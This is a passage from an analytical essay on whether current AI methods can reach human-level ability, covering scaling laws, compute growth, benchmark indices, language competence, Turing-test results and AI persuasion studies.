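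Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could also use data from other fields where it is plentiful, or synthetic data, which is text that models generate. At BabyLM's small scale, synthetic text has helped when mixed with natural text. Charpentier and colleagues report that, in one set of experiments, models improved when recombined fragments of the original sentences made up about half of the training text, and got worse when synthetic text dominated. Results from these small models may not carry over to large ones.

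Synthetic data is more promising where something outside the model can check it. If a model attempts a thousand proofs and software confirms that ten are correct, those ten are good training examples that no person had to write. Software can't check essays this way. Another model can grade them, but then the quality of the examples depends on the grader.

A model that needs a lot of training data can still learn some things quickly once it is trained. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the text they are given, without any change to their parameters. The BabyLM organisers found that their small models couldn't do this reliably. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after a model had read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears. What a model learns from such examples doesn't last once the text is gone, and lasting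 learning after deployment is a harder problem.

For everyday language, poor sample efficiency has mostly raised the cost of training, because the internet contained enough text and developers could afford to train on it. The same is true of mathematics and programming to the extent that software can check a model's attempts. Poor sample efficiency could be a real obstacle for work that leaves few records and takes a long time to judge, such as a year-long research project, unless models can apply enough of what they learn from shorter tasks with plentiful data.

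## Whether more computation keeps producing more ability

Step 4 of the compute argument requires developers to afford far larger training runs than today's. Those runs would be little use if models stopped improving with more computation. The longest record of whether models keep improving comes from pre-training, where researchers can measure a model's error very precisely.

### The scaling formula

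In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. The average error over many tokens is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. A model that gave 32,000 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.4.

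A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses from many training runs. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word of a document. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

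Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a developer gets the most from a fixed compute budget with about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer would make both numbers about 3.2 times larger. The table starts from Chinchilla and increases compute tenfold three times. Its last column expresses the loss as a probability. A model that assigned this probability to every correct token would have the same loss.

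| Training FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above E | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.937 | 0.247 | 14.4% |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^11 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 1.865 | 0.175 | 15.5% |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1.814 | 0.124 | 16.3% |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 4.4 × 10^13 | 1.778 | 0.088 | 16.9% |

The first tenfold increase reduces the loss by 0.072, which is less than 4% of the total but 29% of the loss above E, the only part that training can remove. Each later tenfold increase removes about the same share of the remaining loss above E.

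The lower rows are long extrapolations. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) bases the formula on 245 data points. The largest model had 16 billion parameters and the longest run used 318 billion tokens, so no run took more than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used at least 16,000 times as much computation.

Researchers have already corrected one scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which biased the result towards large models with too little training. Hoffmann's team found that most large models of the time were undertrained.

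*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the 2022 formula has no theoretical basis and fits the data worse than standard machine-learning methods do. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in one method for finding the best model size. For cases where text runs short, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends larger models and fewer passes through the same text, the opposite of what an influential 2023 paper advised.

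These disputes concern the constants and how to divide a budget. The general pattern has held up better. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, curves of the form B/D^b fitted the effect of more text with about 1/24 the average squared error of the best exponential curves.

### What a lower loss leaves out

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a problem. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten tokens where a wrong choice would ruin it. If better training raises the model's probability of choosing correctly at each of the ten from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.022, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from one in ten billion to about 35%. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could reduce the loss by the same amount and leave the model no better at solving problems.

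In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps, and a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what the company considers groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

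*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the losses fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. All three work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to AI doing the research. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up all at once, in which case the faster fall would be temporary.

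Part of the change might not be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he mentions a separate concern, that OpenAI changed its software for dividing text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so losses per token from before and after the switch are not comparable.

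Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a similar curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's losses have also fallen over time, so pre-training is still improving at two leading developers. But OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP. Without that, readers can't work out how much of the improvement came from extra computation.

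### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but each is useful only until the best models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 of them on one scale to compare models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles the way exam boards compare students who took different exams.

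Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the highest ECI so far.

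| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time isn't built into the method. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

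In July 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, wrote in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that progress on the index was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and had been two to three times faster since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and above the trend since 2024. That is 24 points more than GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, or a gain of about 19 points a year. *AI #195*, one of Mowshowitz's newsletters, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2.

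Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point. The date of the earlier acceleration is also less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI tested for one sudden change in the slope, and the real change may have been gradual.

The ECI scale has no human reference point, so it can't show how far a model is from human level. Epoch AI also warns that developers can inflate their models' scores by tuning them for particular benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on the ECI greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. The index is good evidence that models keep getting better at tests across many subjects, but much weaker evidence about their ability to work unsupervised.

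### Diminishing returns

Toby Ord has argued that scaling gives poor returns, because each equal improvement requires several times as much compute as the last. The scaling formula supports him. In the first table, halving the loss above E takes about a hundred times as much compute, and halving it again would multiply the compute by another hundred.

Kaplan's 2020 formula implies that improvement takes far more compute, but it leaves out E, the irreducible loss. It makes loss proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that leaving out E makes the exponents much too small, which exaggerates the compute needed for improvement. The million-fold figure also isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it is for halving the entire loss. By Hoffmann's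 formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because 1.69 of it is irreducible.

The usual reply is that developers' resources have also been growing by multiples. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises a review by John Crox, who estimates that physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 10.7 times a year. At that rate, it increases a hundredfold in about two years. Crox's figures draw on companies' plans as well as past data, and his rate for physical compute is below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI found for language models since 2020. If the compute needed for each gain and the compute available both grow exponentially, progress can be steady. The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line since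 2024, which fits this pattern.

This answers the claim that scaling must already be failing, but the improvements are still expensive, and the answer holds only while compute keeps multiplying. A developer that could only add the same amount of compute each year would soon see very little improvement.

A small fall in loss might also matter more at some levels of loss than at others, as the example of the ten decisive tokens suggests. OpenAI expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence. But it doesn't know what that minimum is, so this is speculation for now.

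### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The scaling formula covers only pre-training. Developers can also use computation for reinforcement learning, or to let a model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI points out that such reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss.

Reinforcement learning gives a model less feedback per token than pre-training, which checks every prediction against the actual next token. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem may be told only whether its answer was right. The advantage is that the model practises the task itself instead of only predicting how people write about it.

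Reinforcement learning is also hard to scale quickly. Epoch AI says it requires many experiments, which cost more on larger models, and good training tasks, which take time to design and collect. Epoch thinks these difficulties, along with pressure from competitors, led OpenAI to concentrate its later-stage training for GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from longer thinking, and that AI was on course to cost more than hiring a person. He has since partly withdrawn the argument because of an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood found that models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more than several years earlier, but mainly because people gave them bigger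 jobs. As the jobs grew, the cost of having an AI complete one stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost.

Redwood's finding comes from one set of mostly software tasks. It is a good answer to the worry about cost, but it doesn't show what share of the gains came from longer thinking. It does suggest some room for more, since a company could let a model think 30 times longer and still pay no more than it would for a person. Wiblin notes that this would be a one-off and sometimes small gain. Prices may also fall further. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology.

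People disagree about how much each method has contributed. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress in that period came from the later training stages and from reasoning. OpenAI puts more emphasis on pre-training, which it thinks creates abilities that the later stages bring out.

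Both could be right, because if reinforcement learning works better on a better pre-trained model, their contributions multiply and there is no unique way to divide the improvement between them. Comparing OpenAI's losses with the ECI supports this. The index kept rising while the losses were almost flat, and when the losses began to fall seven times as fast, the index rose only somewhat faster. The comparison is rough, because the index includes the best models from every developer, not just OpenAI's.

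Anthropic's Mythos model is the best recent case for larger pre-training runs. It is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as the company's previous largest models. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it brought six months of progress in three. Wiblin thought its size might explain the whole jump, because progress over the next two months returned to the old rate. But the pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump fits a later and longer series of scores well only if the slope afterwards is also about 1.6 times steeper. Faster progress after Mythos could come from Anthropic's researchers using the model in their own work, but a few scores from one company can't establish that.

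### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress accounts for nearly half of the growth in Crox's figures, on a logarithmic scale, and is the less certain part. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. The estimates below all come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which quotes Cotra's original discussion at length.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over five years |
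|---|---|---|
| Six fields of computing, slow end (Christiano's reading of a 2013 study by Grace) | 1.26 times | 3 times |
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| Image classification, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7 times | 14 times |
| Optimisation software, 1996–2017 | 1.9 times | 25 times |
| Epoch AI's data, as used by Crox | 3.0 times | 243 times |

Some of this spread comes from the choice of task. Later research found that the measured rate differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the possible improvements, and hard ones. Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards an image classification result from 2012, which had become easy to achieve.

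The gain from a new method can also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore expresses the benefit of switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's as a function of compute. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. By Hoffmann's formula, a smaller model with 20 tokens per parameter could have reached the same loss with about 2.6 times less compute. Under Kaplan's advice, parameters grow with compute C as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. If a developer had followed that advice with a thousand times GPT-3's training compute, the model would have had far fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-3, and a model with 20 tokens per parameter would have needed about 30 times less compute to reach the same loss.

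The same idea therefore gives a 2.6-fold gain at the scale of 2020 and a 30-fold gain at close to the scale of Grok 4. A small experiment could miss most of the benefit. Algorithmic progress also depends partly on physical compute. Some of the threefold annual gain may exist only because training runs were growing so quickly, in which case the gain would shrink if that growth stopped.

### Chips, power and money

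The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new capacity would double every year. A developer that used 3% of new capacity for one run today would need nearly all of it in five years. At Crox's slower rate of 3.6-fold a year, the share would reach about 19% in the same period.

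The supply of advanced chips is difficult to increase. Wiblin says the number of machines that print them is growing by only about 20% a year. The AI industry has grown faster than that partly by taking over production that used to go to phones, computers and games. He expects the industry to absorb a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, leaving little more to take over.

Electricity could become a limit even sooner. Suppose a data centre gets 3 × 10^11 useful FLOP from each joule, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022 can deliver after allowing for cooling and idle time. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would then take about 0.2 gigawatts. If training runs grew 3.6 times a year for five years after Grok 4, the largest run in 2030 would use 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Finishing it in the same time would take almost 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of the average electricity use of the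 United States. Chips that did five times as much per joule would still need more than 20 gigawatts, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Developers could train for longer or spread a run over several sites, but growth of 3.6 times a year until 2030 still looks optimistic.

Money has been less of a constraint so far. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending at perhaps $600 billion in 2026 and thinks it would need about that much revenue each year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Demand for chips is so strong that the rent for an H100 had risen by half since December, even though newer chips are much better. But if spending doubled every year, it would pass $9 trillion in 2030, about 8% of current world output. Investors would fund that only if AI were already earning enormous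 sums.

### If growth slows around 2030

Cotra's estimates help show how much a slowdown would matter. With algorithms improving threefold a year, Grok 4's training run was worth about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Five more years at Crox's rates would bring the largest run to about 1.7 × 10^34. The largest run would pass Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31 in about 2027 and come close to her medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 by 2030. Her long-horizon median of 10^38 would still be almost 6,000 times larger than the 2030 run.

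The table shows how long it would take to make up that difference. In the slower cases, physical compute grows by half each year because chips improve and chip production rises modestly.

| Growth after 2030 | Effective compute per year | Years for each factor of ten | Years from 2030 to 10^38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10.7 times | 1.0 | 4 |
| Physical compute slows | 4.5 times | 1.5 | 6 |
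| Algorithms slow to 1.3 times a year too | 1.95 times | 3.4 | 13 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 1.5 times | 5.7 | 21 |

Even the last case reaches 10^38 by the early 2050s, so a slowdown in 2030 would not by itself refute step 4. The level reached by 2030 matters more. If algorithms have improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year since 2020 and continue at that rate, the largest run in 2030 would be worth about 4 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, below even the short-horizon median. Reaching 10^38 would then take another 25 years at the third row's pace, and longer if power shortages also slowed physical growth well before 2030.

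Step 4 is therefore fairly safe for the lower requirements but depends on sustained algorithmic progress for the highest ones. Slower growth in computing power would weaken the argument from test scores more than Step 4, because the ECI trend since 2024 comes entirely from years when computing power grew very quickly. Nobody has a comparable record of how fast models improve when it grows more slowly.

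## Human-level language use

Language should be the easiest part of step 5 to confirm, because models are pre-trained to predict text. But using a language takes several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as which strings of words make a sentence. Functional competence is using the language to do things in the world, such as asking for a lift or following the plot of a novel.

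Conversation also requires pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "Water!" may be dying of thirst, warning a fellow hiker about a hidden stream or complaining to a waiter.

The distinction between formal and functional competence comes from research on the brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences don't respond when people do arithmetic or work through a logic problem. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess. People with semantic dementia may speak fluently but no longer know that pumpkins are orange. So a language model may have excellent grammar and still reason badly.

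### Grammar

In "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is right next to it. A program that only counted which words occur side by side would get this wrong. Language models usually get it right, and they can do so even in nonsense sentences. They are also somewhat sensitive to very rare constructions, such as "Surprising though I know it may be", whose pattern occurred only 58 times in a collection of seven billion sentences. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that models have largely mastered formal competence in English.

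Dentella and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2023. They asked three OpenAI models whether various sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with people's. The models answered yes too often, and they often gave a different answer when asked the same question again. Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this was the wrong way to test a model's grammar. They instead compared the probabilities that the models assigned to paired sentences, as BLiMP does, and the results agreed closely with people's judgments.

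A model's probabilities show whether it has learned the pattern, while a yes-or-no question also tests whether it can report what it has learned. Most native speakers use grammar far better than they can explain it, so Hu's use of probabilities is the fairer test of formal competence. But a model also needs to make explicit judgments to proofread a letter. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

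### Languages that no child could learn

Noam Chomsky has long argued that children are born knowing the general form of human languages. In a 2023 essay, he and two co-authors wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". On this view, a model would learn a language impossible for children just as readily as English. Such a language might have rules that depend on counting words, whereas the rules of human grammars depend on phrases.

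Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission* by rewriting the BabyLM training text into a dozen impossible languages and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each. They shuffled the tokens of every sentence in some languages, either at random or by a fixed rule, and reversed all or part of each sentence in others. In a third group, the counting languages, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words or four tokens after the verb. Each group had a control language that was English or very close to it. In the control for the counting languages, the marker came straight after the verb.

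The controls were always the easiest to learn, but the margins varied widely. The randomly shuffled language had by far the highest perplexity (the exponential of the loss), followed by the languages with a fixed shuffle. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages almost matched theirs. A more sensitive test did find a difference for the counting languages. Models trained on them learned to predict the marker in the right place, but less strongly than the control model did.

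The result for random shuffling is weak evidence, because even an ideal learner would find randomly shuffled sentences harder to predict than English. High perplexity therefore doesn't show that the model failed to learn. The fixed shuffles are better evidence because they can be undone. An ideal learner would eventually predict them as well as English, but GPT-2 predicted them less well.

Tim Hunter argued in 2025 that the experiment doesn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, because even the control rule for the verb marker can be stated by position, as "zero words after the verb". *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary, because nothing explains why one should count as more impossible than another. *Studies with impossible languages falsify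 LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that models learned several of the impossible languages easily and had most trouble with the random one, and concludes the opposite of what Kallini did.

Tests on other languages have also weakened the original result. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that how well models learned a language did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), GPT-2 often found an impossible variant easier to learn than the real language it came from. By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that models differed in how well they learned real and impossible languages. The claim that models learn every impossible language as easily as a real one now looks too strong, but there is little evidence that they share people's sense of which languages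 are possible.

This objection matters more for linguistics than for the claim about human-level AI. A model that could learn languages that people can't would be no worse at English. Chomsky seems to accept this, since in 2019 he compared deep learning to a bulldozer, a useful tool from which we learn nothing about human language. His objection would matter for human-level AI if models needed human-like biases to learn well, but so far developers have made up for the lack of them by training models on far more words than a child hears.

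Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn complex grammar without built-in grammatical rules. Roni Katzir replied that the models are poor theories of human language, partly because they need far more data than children do and lack the biases that guide children. Piantadosi's examples are strong evidence that text contains enough information to learn grammar from, but they don't show how children learn it from so much less data. Mahowald and colleagues take a similar middle position, crediting models with overturning claims that nobody could learn hierarchical sentence structure from the statistics of text.

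### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection, that a system trained only on form (the text itself) can't learn meaning. They defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker wants to convey about something outside language. *Large Language Models* (2023) notes that this distinction between form and meaning resembles the one between formal and functional competence.

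In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict the speakers' replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers.

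The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only offer vague praise, because it doesn't know what coconuts are. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and its answers were useless.

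One reply is that the octopus has very little to learn from. It sees only the messages of two people, while a language model is trained on text that includes engineering manuals and survivors' accounts of bear attacks. Such text contains a lot of information about how the world works. Mahowald and colleagues think that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because people put so much of their knowledge into words.

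Another reply is that current models learn from more than form. In reinforcement learning, a model can run a program and learn from whether it works, and many models also learn from images or sound. This doesn't refute the argument about pure text, but it makes the argument less relevant to today's systems.

The thought experiment also combines a testable prediction with a definition. The prediction is that a system trained on form will fail when someone needs practical help with an unfamiliar problem. The definition implies that even perfect advice wouldn't show that the system meant anything by it. That may be true, but the islander mainly needs advice that works, and only the prediction matters for a claim about competence. GPT-2's failure was a poor guide to what larger models trained in other ways would do.

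### Meaning in context

Language models' functional competence was still patchy when Mahowald and colleagues revised their paper in April 2024. They looked at formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Models could recognise "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English, yet had trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics. They also produced text like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."

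On tests of pragmatics, models did well with metaphors and polite lies but worse with sarcasm and jokes. Some researchers claimed that models could work out what people believe. They tested this with stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. A model passes if it predicts that the absent character will look in the old place. But when the story added that somebody had told the absent character about the move, models did worse than chance.

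These results come from GPT-4 and older models, so they show where those models had difficulty but are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Models learned grammar from predicting text alone, but they improved at many functional tasks through extra training on those tasks or on human feedback. This supports the broad reading of "current methods" over the claim that pre-training would be enough.

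The brain's division of labour between formal and functional language abilities may suggest that models need one too, but it doesn't show that every competent system does. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without separate parts could in theory behave in the same way. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), if the two abilities aren't separate inside models, developers may need new designs or training procedures to separate them.

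### Passing as a person

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. He started from a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be a woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction, not from this criterion. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

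In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose which was the person. With suitable instructions, three AI systems passed as the person at least 50% of the time, so the interrogators did no better than guessing. In the 2025 version of the study, each conversation lasted five minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time.

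That gap suggests that the test depends heavily on style. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Interrogators picked GPT-4o as the human 21% of the time and ELIZA 23%, although GPT-4o was far better at almost any use of language. A system may fail because it is too polite or knows too much. Jones and Bergen themselves question how well the test measures intelligence.

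The pass still matters, because a system that couldn't follow a conversation would be easy to catch. The result may not hold everywhere, since the cues that make someone seem human differ between cultures. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed the three-party test in Finland, but asks whether the same model would pass in other social worlds.

### Persuading strangers

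Persuasion is a more demanding test of functional competence, because the speaker has to change what someone else thinks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

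| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI | 9.7 |
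| AI models | 6 | Instructions to provide information | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. In coaching sessions, they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, persuasion closely tracked the number of claims, whether or not they were true, and participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders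 made false ones.

The AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters when it wrote at their pace, and more persuasive without that limit. Its lead might be smaller in speech, because people speak at around 150 words a minute, whereas the debaters typed about 34, and a listener would need about two minutes to hear a 294-word reply. The rules also prevented the debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, which may have slowed them down.

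In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. This is better evidence than an opinion rating because participants gave up real money, though only a small amount.

Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

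### Speech, smaller languages and longer relationships

Systems have done much worse when people can hear them. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine speech systems from 2025 and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time. In recordings of two people, they judged the second speaker to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

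The systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said, at least in conversations that typically lasted under a minute. They fell short mainly in how they spoke. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". Li's team had removed many human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't imitate them, so the real gap in live conversation was probably wider.

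Newer systems can listen and speak at the same time, which makes interruptions possible, but knowing when to interrupt is harder. According to *DuplexGen* (2026), models trained on recordings of people may learn the general timing of conversation without learning what listeners expect in a particular situation. Someone giving directions may welcome an interruption that would be rude during a confession. These problems affect how natural a system sounds more than what it can say, and a user who only wants information may not care about them.

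The lack of text is a more basic problem for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that success in English will extend to all of them, especially to signed languages and others very different from English. A model can transfer some of what it learned from languages with more text. The BabyLM results also suggest that 100 million words are enough to learn a good deal of grammar, but many languages have far less text than that.

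None of these conversations lasted long enough to test how well a model builds common ground, the knowledge that two people share and know that they share. Old friends can refer to a whole holiday with one word. A model can do something similar within a conversation if it still has the earlier text, but doing so over months requires lasting memory. GPT-5 scored zero for this in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

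### Which standards models have met

In written English, models now match ordinary adults on grammar, at least when trained on far more text than a child encounters. They can also pass as a person in a five-minute chat when given the right persona, and can persuade strangers at least as well as champion debaters. Developers achieved all of this with current methods, broadly defined, so step 5 holds for a large part of everyday written language.

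The speech systems of 2025 fell clearly short of ordinary speakers, and no model has learned English as well as a child does from as few words. There isn't enough evidence to say that models match ordinary speakers in most smaller languages or in conversations that continue over months.

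## Human-level reasoning

Reasoning means reaching a conclusion that isn't already in memory. Working out from a timetable which train reaches Paris before noon takes reasoning, whereas naming the capital of France only takes recall. Most real problems require both, since even a new proof relies on remembered theorems.

It is hard to tell reasoning from recall in a language model, because nobody knows everything in its training data. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and found published work that he had missed.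 A fair test of reasoning needs problems whose solutions the model hasn't seen, even in a slightly different form.

### Writing out the steps

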